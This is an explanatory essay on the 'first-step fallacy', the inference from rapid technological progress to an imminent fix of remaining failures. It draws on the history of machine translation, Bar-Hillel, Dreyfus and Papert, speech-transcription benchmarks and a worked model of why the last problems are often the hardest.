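# Why rapid progress in a technology leads people to expect that its remaining failures will soon be fixed

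## The inference from rapid progress to a quick fix

When a technology improves quickly, people often expect that its remaining failures will soon be fixed. They infer this from the rapid progress, though they seldom spell out the argument. A neutral name for this step is the inference to a quick fix. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) call it the first-step fallacy, a term that also appears in the title of Dreyfus's *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The word "fallacy" prejudges the matter, because the inference is sometimes sound.

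In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson for students about large language models (the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), Bergstrom and West paraphrase people's argument that these programs can't yet do mathematics, write a good scientific paper or stop making things up, "but they will only get better". Bergstrom and West regard most of this as hype, but the hope about mathematics did come true. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, while still failing at some tasks that look simple, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

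Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology's capability has risen sharply.
2. The failures that remain are of the same kind as the failures that developers have already fixed.
3. Whatever drove the gains (more data, faster chips, better methods, more money) will continue.
4. The developers say that the next version will fix what remains.

Therefore the developers will soon fix the remaining failures.

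The sharp rise is usually the easiest premise to support, but it only describes the past. A forecast also requires that the forces behind the rise continue, and that they work on the remaining failures as they did on the earlier ones. Either condition can hold without the other. A company may keep doubling its data every year without fixing a failure that never came from a lack of data. Or more data would fix the failure, but the company runs out of data.

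The developers' statement is testimony, which is a different sort of evidence from the trend. It could support the conclusion even without a trend if the developers have a fix that outsiders haven't seen. But it is weak evidence if they would say the same thing whether or not they had one.

People can easily miss the premise that the remaining failures resemble the old ones, because the word "failures" covers both. The premise also fits everyday experience with people, whose skill at one task is often a fair guide to their skill at similar ones. By contrast, The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes current AI as excellent on certain problems and surprisingly bad on others that seem much the same.

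### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and they differ a great deal in strength:

- The technology will improve.
- This named failure will be gone by a named date.
- The technology will come to do every task.

The claim that a technology will improve is very modest, because one fewer error of any kind in a thousand would make it true. The claim that a particular failure will be gone by a certain date is much easier to prove wrong. It also requires a threshold for what counts as "gone", so that someone can check it on that date.

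The claim about every task covers failures that nobody has found yet. A single lasting exception would make it false, but people often state it without a date, so they can always say that the next version will fix any exception. Bergstrom and West summarize this attitude as "Just wait another six months." Some forecasters do give a date. Bergstrom and West quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast allows some exceptions, but it still needs far more evidence than a forecast of further improvement.

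An undated claim about every task is also less useful than it looks, because it does not tell us when any particular failure will be fixed. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk to an audience that leaned towards expecting very powerful AI soon, Toner argued that AI may keep getting better while still failing in important and confusing places. Toner considers this compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run. Toner criticises forecasters who see a solid trend, skip to its endpoint and lose interest in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, which affect how long people wait for a particular fix.

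### An invented example

Imagine a system that turns recorded speech into text. Two years ago it got 40% of the words wrong, and now it gets 10% wrong. It still fails when people talk over one another.

Both figures come from a benchmark, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines as test data combined with a way of scoring, chosen by researchers to represent some task or ability. Suppose this one contains 1,000 words, 900 from people speaking alone and 100 from moments when voices overlap. The totals of 40% and 10% don't show how the errors divide between the two kinds of speech. Here are two divisions that produce the same totals.

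| Speech in the test | Words | Overlap errors stand still: then | Now | Overlap errors halve: then | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 900 | 320 | 20 | 310 | 55 |
| Overlapping voices | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |

If the number of overlap errors did not change, all of the progress came from clear speech, and the system still gets 80 of the 100 overlapped words wrong. Those 80 words now make up four fifths of its errors. If the overlap errors halved, the system has become better at both clear and overlapped speech. An outsider who hears only "from 40% to 10%" cannot tell which happened.

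It is reasonable to expect further improvement either way, but there is little room for it while overlap errors aren't falling. Perfect transcription of speech where only one person is talking would still leave 80 errors, or 8%.

Past progress does not support the claim that the overlap failure will be gone by the end of next year. If the number of those errors stayed the same, there is no improvement to project forward. If it halved, the improvement is too slow. At the same pace, the system would still get about 32 of the 100 overlapped words wrong a year from now, and about 11 wrong four years from now.

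The transcription test contains only words to write down, so even a perfect score would be very weak evidence of whether the system will ever notice sarcasm or take usable minutes of a meeting.

The example is realistic. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven real transcription systems on recordings with several speakers. Within the same stretches of audio, it compared utterances that nobody talked over with utterances that another voice overlapped for at least half their length. Heavy overlap raised every system's word-recognition error rate by 27 to 39 percentage points. Two of the seven systems were versions of one product. The stronger version made fewer word-recognition errors overall (19.3% against 23.5%), but overlap added 27.3 points to the error rates of both. The stronger version may well have been better on overlapped speech too, but the gap between overlapped and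 clear speech had not narrowed.

Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, divided the total error much as the table does. In one set of office meetings, 32% of the segments contained overlap, and these accounted for about 90% of the errors. Those segments also held about three quarters of the words, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of overlap. As a share of the words spoken, one system's error rate was 29% in the segments with overlap and 8% in the rest (the measure also counts words credited to the wrong speaker). Another system, which used seven microphones instead of one and separated the voices before transcribing them, reduced the 29% to 18%. A different design can therefore reduce this kind of failure, whether or not further work on the same design would. Neither study follows systems over several years, so neither can show whether errors on real overlapping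 speech are staying level or halving.

### Level, rate and extrapolation

The level of performance is how well a system does now, and the rate of progress is how fast that level changes. For example, a transcription system might get 10% of words wrong after halving its error rate in each of the past two years. A court that needs 99% of words right cannot use this system, despite its rapid progress, but could use one whose error rate fell only from 1.2% to 1% over the same period. "Four times better in two years" describes the rate of progress, but people can easily mistake it for a description of the level.

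The level of error also depends on what is in the benchmark. Suppose the error rate on overlapped words stays the same, but someone rebuilds the 1,000-word test with 300 overlapped words instead of 100. The same system now gets about 26% of the words wrong.

People get from a rate to a future level by extrapolating, which means extending a past trend beyond the data to predict later values. One difficulty is choosing the shape of the curve. The errors fell by 30 percentage points in two years, so a straight line reaches zero in eight months and then goes below zero, which is impossible. A curve that halves every year gives 5% next year and 2.5% the year after. Both fit the two known points exactly. But if the overlap errors stay at 8%, both predictions will soon be wrong, because the total cannot fall below that.

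The other difficulty is choosing what to extrapolate. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of lecture notes, compares extending a trend with assuming that tomorrow will look like today, and neither method is better in general. In late February 2020, extending the trend in Covid cases gave a useful warning, while extending the trend in available intensive-care beds would have suggested that little was about to change. Trends also run into limits. Tesla's revenue grew by around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace the company would account for more than half of the US economy by 2035, so the growth will probably slow before then. The lecturer nevertheless thinks that most people underestimate how long trends last. In the case of the transcription system, someone who cares about overlapping voices should extend the trend for overlapping voices, but the developer may never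 have published it.

Where there is no trend to extend, a forecaster can instead use a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), another chapter of the same notes, gives a rule of thumb for events that have never happened. If an event has had *n* chances to happen, the rule puts its probability at the next chance at 1/(*n* + 2). Under this rule, a person who came late to the first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third. If the transcription developer has released four versions and none of them solved the overlap problem, the fifth has about a 17% chance of solving it.

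This rule is crude. It ignores anything special about the fifth version, such as a new method for separating voices, and the choice of comparable cases leaves much room for wishful thinking or gloom. For example, the overlap problem fits both "faults that a software company has promised to repair" and "faults that have survived four versions", which may have very different base rates. The notes recommend using the simplest comparison class available, or an average over several.

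### A question of strength

The inference to a quick fix is inductive. The premises of a good inductive argument give its conclusion some degree of support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, but they don't guarantee it as true premises do in a valid deductive argument. Even the best inductive reasoning can therefore lead from true premises to a false conclusion. In an example from the encyclopedia's *The Problem of Induction*, a sound forecast of summer sunshine in the desert turns out to be false.

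The inference from rapid progress to a fix should be judged by how strong it is in each case. No evidence about the future could guarantee a fix, so the lack of a guarantee is no objection, and one missed date does not show that the reasoning behind it was bad. For the transcription system, the strength of the inference depends on whether the overlap errors themselves have been falling, for how long, what brought them down, and how far they still have to fall by the date in question, all of which can be found out. If overlap errors have halved, the evidence for an eventual fix is fairly good, but the evidence for a fix next year is poor. If they have not fallen, a forecast of a fix has to rest on something other than the trend, such as a new design or a developer with a good record.

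The opposite error is to conclude from a present failure that the technology, or the approach behind it, can never overcome that failure. The mathematician Turing (1950) thought that people who say "you will never be able to make one to do X" about machines are also mostly generalizing, from the thousands of limited machines they have seen. Their conclusion therefore needs testing against the record, just as the inference to a quick fix does.

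## The first-step fallacy and its origin in machine translation

The first-step fallacy gets its name from the early attempts to translate languages by computer, which began with modest hopes. In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener whether a computer could translate at least scientific texts, even if inelegantly. Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for a mechanical method to be very promising, according to *The precursors and the pioneers*, a chapter of John Hutchins's history of the field. Weaver persisted, and in July 1949 he sent about 200 acquaintances a memorandum that launched machine translation as a field of research in the United States.

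### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, in New York, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the experiment was small-scale but still led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future. The demonstration made the front pages of the *New York Times* and other major newspapers the next day (Hutchins, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*). Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, tried to restrain the enthusiasm by calling the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But the comparison also implied that practical machine translation would follow, as airliners had followed the first flight.

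In a press report that Hutchins (1994) reproduces, Dr Hurd of IBM expected a machine designed for translation to be ready "within three to five years", by which time the Georgetown scholars hoped to finish the linguistic side. Hurd also pointed out that the existing computer could store roughly a million five-letter words, while the latest unabridged Webster's dictionary had 600,000 entries. Judged by storage alone, most of the remaining work was adding words, but a fuller dictionary also lists more meanings for each word, and the program has to choose between them. The demonstration barely tested that ability because its sentences were made from only 250 words.

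Machine translation research then grew quickly. In 1952, the Israeli philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that the whole world had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in 1952, on a budget of around $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958 it had 200 to 250, and they had spent about $3 million that year. He visited almost all the major American groups in the autumn of 1958, and wrote that early progress had given many researchers the strong feeling "that a working system is just around the corner". One of the Georgetown groups was still claiming that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was attainable in the near future.

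Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research in ten years (Dreyfus, 1965, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*), but the expected success did not come. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It found the early translations of simple or selected text deceptively encouraging, because later systems did much worse on ordinary scientific prose. The US government then withdrew most of its funding for machine translation.

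### Bar-Hillel's diagnosis

Bar-Hillel thought the optimism was understandable, because researchers had solved many problems quite quickly and an expert reader could often make good use of the output. But he described the solved problems as "many but just the simplest ones" and thought the few that remained were very hard. He was therefore rejecting the assumption, behind the argument for a quick fix, that the remaining failures were of the same kind as the old ones.

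Expert readers also made the output look better than it was. In an early experiment, Booth and Richens produced a word-by-word translation of a French passage about plant hormones. It contains the string "hormone m of growth act m on certain m species", where "m" marks a plural. A plant scientist can work out what this means, but only by supplying the grammar and subject knowledge that the method lacks. Richens had similarly noticed that scientists who knew the subject but were unsure of the grammar translated much better than linguists who knew only the grammar.

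Some groups had accepted that they could not get every sentence right, and aimed instead for fluent English that was correct about 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous because a reader may not be able to tell that a fluent, grammatical sentence is wrong. Suppose a program mistranslates ten of the 200 sentences in an article. If the ten are gibberish, the reader can send just those to a translator. But if they read as well as the rest, someone has to check all 200 against the original. Bar-Hillel preferred a program that printed several possible translations wherever it could not decide, and let a human editor choose.

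Third, Bar-Hillel (1960) warned of the "80% fallacy" in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey. He took the term from a 1955 chapter by Bull, Africa and Teichroew. The fallacy is to assume that effort is proportional to progress, so that if the first 80% of a problem took four years to solve, the remaining 20% will take one. Bar-Hillel expected the remainder to take many times the original four years, and he thought a few percent could not be solved with any conceivable effort.

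He used an example to show why people make this mistake. A Russian sentence has twenty words, about a dozen of them ambiguous, which together allow a few tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four still has three possible renderings, 81 versions remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The job looks nearly finished because more than 99% of the candidates have gone, but about a third of the ambiguous words are still undecided, and someone who picked at random would have only a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four right.

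The percentage is impressive because the numbers of renderings are multiplied together. Settling any word that has three renderings removes two thirds of the remaining candidates, whether that word was easy or hard to settle. So the count of candidates doesn't measure how difficult the last four words are. Bar-Hillel thought even this example overstated what the methods of the time could do, because he estimated that they left at least five or six words open. But he had no measurements of effort to support "many times", and he admitted to speaking "rather dogmatically" about the number of words left open.

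He thought the belief in a quick fix also did practical harm. Computers could already have helped human translators, but researchers and the agencies that funded them were waiting for full automation instead.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is about the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy called John finally finds his toy box. Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader of English takes it to mean the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could enable a computer to do the same.

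He argued that the grammar of the sentence allows both meanings and that the neighbouring words don't settle the matter either. In "The pen was in the inkstand" the pen is for writing, while in "The inkstand was in the pen" it is almost certainly an enclosure, although both sentences contain the same words. A program that linked "pen" with "inkstand" would choose the writing pen both times and get the second sentence wrong. A reader understands the original sentence by knowing that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. That fact is not in the story about John, and dictionaries did not supply it.

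Weaver had suggested in his memorandum that enough surrounding text would always settle the meaning of a word. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge to interpret the text. A whole paragraph or even a whole book would not help a computer that had no information about the size of toy boxes.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues always suggested first that the machine be given the facts it lacked. He said this would require a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that one could imagine a machine that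 made the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how to build one that made them when a person would.

This is a good argument that researchers in 1960 were nowhere near a solution, but the lack of a proposal at that time does not show that no solution is possible. Bar-Hillel moved between the two claims, writing in some places that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future" and in others that it was unattainable altogether.

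Language models got around the encyclopedia problem in a way that Bar-Hillel did not consider. Developers train them to predict words in enormous quantities of text, and in the process the models learn a lot about what things are like and where they usually go, without anyone writing down the facts one by one. Weaver's belief that surrounding words could settle a word's meaning was therefore closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed, although the words that matter are mostly in texts other than the one being translated.

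Current chatbots can translate the pen sentence. On its own that would prove little, because the sentence is famous and their training data probably contains discussions of it. Unfamiliar sentences make a better test. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave nine language models, GPT-5.5 among them, Mandarin sentences to translate into English, and varied whether a word's usual meaning made sense in the sentence. Where it did, the models gave the usual translation 86% of the time. Where it did not, they gave it 71% of the time. So the plausibility of the whole sentence affects how they translate a word, as it does for human readers. It can also lead them astray, since a faithful translator should sometimes report that an odd thing was in an odd place. (Bar-Hillel allowed for this too: the story about John might be a fairy tale.)

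In the main experiment, the prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning, such as "apple" for the Mandarin word for "programmer". The models used the new meaning in 86% of cases when the sentence suited it, as a sentence about ripeness would, and in 64% when the sentence suited the usual meaning. When the prompt used "may mean" instead of "means", the figures were 75% and 39%. The models' interpretations thus depended on both the instruction and what made sense in the sentence, and sense had more influence when the instruction was tentative. This task is easier than the inkstand pair because "ripe" and "apple" often occur together, so a program could succeed partly by association.

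The same experiments also produced failures that Bar-Hillel would have recognized. Even when the prompt told the models to ignore the new definitions, seven of the nine used them in most of their answers. A sentence about a programmer's job is then translated as a sentence about an apple, possibly in fluent English. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that having a model write out its reasoning first can help with context. But this doesn't work reliably. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at ignoring the definitions when told to, but led two versions of another model, Qwen, to adopt the new meanings almost everywhere. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation of legal translation from Italian into South Tyrolean German, in which the best model used the required terms only 64.5% of the time,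 so Bar-Hillel's human editor would still have to correct its translations.

Bar-Hillel was right to doubt the predicted dates. The machine that IBM expected within three to five years did not appear, and neither did the system said to be just around the corner. He was wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen". Someone who took his advice in 1960 would have planned sensibly for the next few decades but badly underestimated what computers could eventually do.

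### How the fallacy got its name

Bar-Hillel later extended his diagnosis from translation to computing in general, and called the mistake "the fallacy of the first step". He argued that going from no ability at a task to a poor performance is usually a much smaller step than going from a poor performance to a correct one. People who see a computer do something badly for the first time assume that they need only wait for it to do it well. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes how Bar-Hillel tried to illustrate this with chess at a conference in October 1967. He planned to say that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a game well will not necessarily play the rest well.

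The day before Bar-Hillel's talk, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert claimed at the same conference that a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT, played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel added to his prepared remarks that he seemed to be wrong, and that he was sad about the blunder but pleased about the program. Later he went to MIT and played against it. For nine moves the program replied within a second or so, always with a standard move. On the tenth, Bar-Hillel deliberately played a move that no expert would recommend. The program took about a minute and a half and then made such a bad mistake that he was clearly going to win.

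The game fits his example closely. The quick replies suggest that the program was taking its opening moves from a stored list, in which case they were no evidence of how it would play once the list ran out. But the same program had already beaten another sceptic, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and Papert arranged a game in which Greenblatt's program beat him soundly. In its first tournament the program lost four games and drew one, according to the anthropology blog CASTAC, and its first opponent there was a national master. These results give a fair idea of how well the program played in 1967, but they don't help predict how well chess programs would eventually play.

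Dreyfus did more than anyone to spread the idea. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* he described "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" as the recurrent pattern of AI research. He treated machine translation as the model case and quoted Bar-Hillel's account of it at length. He looked for the same sequence in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition, though he wrote that pattern recognition had had no simple early successes. In his later book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he credited Bar-Hillel with naming it the "fallacy of the successful first step" and applied the term to Herbert Simon's forecasts for AI.

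Dreyfus also made the most famous comparison. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. His brother Stuart, an engineer, later used a monkey instead of a man in the comparison. In 2012 Dreyfus was still arguing the same point, saying that climbing a hill gives no assurance that one will reach the sky by carrying on.

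The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the idea in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts about AI. The first is the belief that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". Her examples are announcements that called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 first steps, or steps, towards something much more general. Like Dreyfus, she thinks people keep overlooking the obstacle of common sense, which the pen sentence also requires.

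### A weak thesis and a strong thesis

These writers defend two different claims under the same name. The weak claim is that early success is not sufficient evidence that the rest will follow. The strong claim is that no continuum leads from the first step to the goal, so the first step was never progress towards it.

Dreyfus set out the difference in 1965 by asking whether progress in AI was like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each further gain takes more effort than the last, or like the man climbing the tree, who can never reach the moon however high he climbs. The weak thesis is compatible with both comparisons, but the strong thesis holds only if the second is right. By 1972 Dreyfus had chosen the second, writing that the areas of intelligent behaviour are discontinuous and "that the boundary is near".

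The record of machine translation supports the weak thesis. The 1954 demonstration was a real success, but the forecasts based on it failed. How much an early success tells us about later progress depends largely on whether the first step includes a small version of the hard part of the problem. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, but Papert (1968) pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that one of their great contributions was an aircraft the pilot could control. Later aircraft needed that too. The Georgetown program did not contain even a small version of the knowledge that readers use to interpret "pen". A sceptic could have seen at the time that Dostert's comparison with Kitty Hawk was wrong, because Wiener had named the vagueness of word meanings as the main difficulty seven years earlier.

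The strong thesis is much harder to defend. The tree comparison is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees don't reach the moon. Nobody had comparable knowledge about translation programs in 1965, and the dispute was about whether they were more like trees or early rockets.

Papert defended his own field against Dreyfus in a long, openly hostile memo, but several of its arguments are good. He wrote that Dreyfus took the failure of a particular method as a sign that no method could work. He said Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. And he argued that Dreyfus judged the field by its earliest programs, and so mistook researchers' move to specialized technical problems, which happens in any maturing science, for stagnation.

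Papert also used Greenblatt's chess program to put Dreyfus in a dilemma. If Dreyfus said the program was not a significant advance because it was no world champion, he was demanding more than ordinary human ability, and researchers who hoped for less were not deluding themselves. If he admitted that it was significant, his way of finding the boundary of what computers could do had failed for chess, and there was no reason to trust it for translation. Dreyfus answered in a note to his 1972 book that his remark about amateur chess had been a correct report of the state of the art in 1965, but even if it was, it was not evidence of a boundary.

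Papert proposed asking what kind of barrier stands in the way, and distinguished four:

- Turing barriers are absolute: no finite machine can do the task.
- Theory barriers come from what people don't yet know.
- Economic barriers come from a lack of money or computing power.
- People barriers come from a shortage of talented researchers.

The machine that reads print is an example of how easily people confuse them. Bar-Hillel, for all his caution, had passed on an estimate in 1959 that a reliable and versatile one was about five years away. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that the time was up and that the machine seemed further off than ever. Papert answered that the difficulty was almost entirely one of cost, because the machine had to read more cheaply than a typist, and that several dozen kinds were now on sale. (Several dozen kinds of reader are not the same thing as one versatile reader, so Dreyfus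 had a point about the date.)

Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, conclude that Dreyfus kept mistaking theory barriers for Turing barriers. They admire Papert, but later events support their conclusion. Computers have since beaten the world chess champion, and machine translation has become useful. Bar-Hillel made the same mistake about the universal encyclopedia. Even so, knowing that a problem is only a theory barrier does not help much in predicting when it will be solved. Such a barrier can last for decades, far longer than people waiting for the next version expect.

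Dreyfus has a possible defence. In 1972 he wrote that alchemists failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, and that physicists eventually managed it, but only by working on the nucleus instead of using the alchemists' methods. Perhaps programs built from handwritten rules were a dead end in the same way, and language models succeeded because they used a different method. This version of the strong thesis is more plausible, but it applies to only one approach and doesn't tell us how soon someone will find a better one. It also doesn't justify his 1965 prediction that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort from digital ones, since language models run on digital computers.

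Dreyfus also saw the fallacy in the other route. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron, a simple machine that learned from examples. In June 1963 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that Rosenblatt expected to have a machine by that autumn that could listen to any conversation and type it out. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus called the high hopes for such machines "a perfect illustration" of the fallacy. His criticism was fair as far as the date went, since transcription systems still struggle when people talk over one another. But Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks, which include language models, so it turned out to be a real first step. Dreyfus did concede in another note that a sufficiently complex network might in theory be able to learn.

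Mitchell's position is more cautious than the Dreyfus passage she quotes. In 2021 she wrote that the path to human-level AI was unclear and that researchers still disagreed about whether bigger networks and more data would be enough, which is close to the weak thesis. Her examples also differ more than a single label suggests. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was poor evidence about any other ability. GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and that flexibility is at least part of what people mean by general intelligence. It was reasonable to call GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence, though its abilities did not show how many more steps were needed.

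A further objection concerns Mitchell's second fallacy, the belief that the same things are easy or hard for machines as for people. If chess and Go turned out to be easy for computers, mathematics might be too. In 2021 it was sensible to reply that chess and Go are finite games with fixed rules, while mathematics is open-ended, but that reply is much weaker now that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad questions. Mitchell also counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, the year before ChatGPT appeared. She listed translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for them.

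## Why the failures that remain may be harder than those already fixed

Bar-Hillel wrote in 1960 that translation researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. He was judging from one field, but there is a general reason to expect the same of any technology. Developers tend to fix the easy problems first, even if nobody plans it, because they take less time, so the problems that remain are harder on average than the original ones. This selection effect weakens the premise that the remaining failures resemble those already fixed, and the more problems developers have fixed, the weaker the premise becomes.

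Statisticians know the effect from studying mixed populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of former prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out of prison. The same decline would appear even if no individual became less likely to reoffend, provided that one group was likely to reoffend and another was unlikely to. The first group would mostly return to prison early, so the people still free would increasingly come from the second.

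Vaupel and Yashin apply the same reasoning to oil. Over the previous century, finding a given amount of oil had taken more and more drilling. Geologists may have become better at their job and still found less per well, because their predecessors had already found the biggest and most accessible fields.

### An example with 100 problems

Statisticians call the rate at which members leave a population a hazard rate. The equivalent for a technology is a fix rate, the chance per unit of time that developers fix a remaining problem.

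A hypothetical technology has 100 known problems. Eighty are easy, each with a constant fix rate of 1 per year, so each takes a year to fix on average. The other 20 are hard, each with a constant fix rate of 0.05 per year, so each takes 20 years on average. The average number of problems left after *t* years is 80*e*^(−*t*) + 20*e*^(−0.05*t*). The results in the table are rounded to whole numbers, so some rows don't add up exactly. The last column shows a variation in which effort grows.

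| Years | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | All problems left | Forecast from the first year | All left if effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 29 | 19 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 11 | 18 | 29 | 23 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 | 21 | 11 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 18 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

In the first year, the developers fix about 51 easy problems and one hard one, and the total falls by 52%. After five years about 16 problems remain, nearly all of them hard, whereas an observer who expected the same percentage reduction every year would have forecast fewer than 3.

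The overall fix rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of remaining problems that are easy and hard. At the start it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.81 per year. After five years, only 3% of the remaining problems are easy, and the overall rate has fallen to 0.08. It falls because most of the easy problems have been fixed, even though no problem has become harder and the developers are just as skilled.

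The observer would have trouble noticing the mistake early. After two years the forecast is 23 problems and the true average is 29, a gap that luck could easily produce. After three years the gap is about ten problems, which is harder to explain by luck.

How long a problem has lasted is therefore evidence of how hard it is. A problem picked at random at the start has a 20% chance of being hard. That chance is 39% for a problem that remains after one year, and 97% for one that remains after five. This is one justification for the rule of thumb in the lecture notes on base rates, which lowers the estimated chance of success after every failed attempt. In this example, a problem that has lasted four years has about a 10% chance of being fixed in the fifth.

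The example also gives a version of Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy. Take the work that developers do on one problem in one year as a unit. On average the 80 easy problems need 80 units and the 20 hard ones need 400. The last fifth of the problems thus takes five times as much work as all the rest, where someone who commits the fallacy would expect a quarter as much. (The factor of five comes from the invented rates, so it isn't evidence for Bar-Hillel's estimate.)

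### When effort grows

So far the developers have put the same effort into each problem every year. If their effort doubles each year instead, and both fix rates double with it, about 4 problems remain after five years rather than 16.

The number of remaining problems falls by 52% in the first year and 56% in the second, but by only 33% in each of the next two, because the easy problems are nearly gone and the fix rate for the hard ones is still low. The yearly reductions then grow to 55% in the fifth year and 80% in the sixth. By the end of the sixth year, an average of 0.9 problems remain, slightly fewer than the 1.3 in the naive forecast. An observer who concluded in the fourth year that progress had stalled would have been too pessimistic.

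The developers need about 14.5 times their original effort to remove 52% of the hard problems in a year. If their effort doubles every year, they pass that level in the fifth year. If it grows by 7% a year, they need about 40 years to reach that level, and 15 problems remain after the first five years.

Expecting progress to keep its pace therefore means assuming that the driver of past gains will grow fast enough to offset the selection effect. If the driver only continues at its present level, progress slows.

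Developers can also move their effort from the problems they have fixed to the ones that remain. The example leaves this out, since each problem gets the same attention however few are left. If the developers kept doing 100 units of work a year and spread them over the remaining problems, they would finish all 480 units in just under five years. This is a best case because it assumes that everyone who once worked on 100 problems can work just as productively on the last one. In practice, they would duplicate much of each other's work.

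### The research effort behind Moore's law

No one knows in advance how quickly a real problem will be fixed, but economists have measured how much research a steady improvement requires. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

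The factor depends on whose research is counted. For the 2017 version of the study, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. The narrowest definition of chip research gave a factor of 8 and the broadest a factor of 26. Counting only Intel gave 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so much of that factor reflects Intel's growth. If the early records miss some research, all these factors are too high.

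Bloom and colleagues also found that the average researcher's contribution to raising crop yields fell by about 5% a year. The average contribution to reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease fell at a similar rate.

Moore's law is evidence for both sides. Each doubling in transistor counts took more work than the last, but people who simply extended the trend were right for nearly half a century because the chip industry kept increasing its research to match, by an average of just under 7% a year. The same growth would barely help in the example with 100 problems. How fast research must grow depends on how much harder a technology's remaining problems are, which outsiders rarely know.

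Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their definition of an idea fits the expectation of a quick fix well, because someone who expects errors to halve every year is also forecasting exponential change. Their figures don't show why sustaining exponential growth takes increasing effort. Chip companies may have used up the easy improvements first, or each doubling may be harder than the last. A forecast that assumes constant effort fails in both cases.

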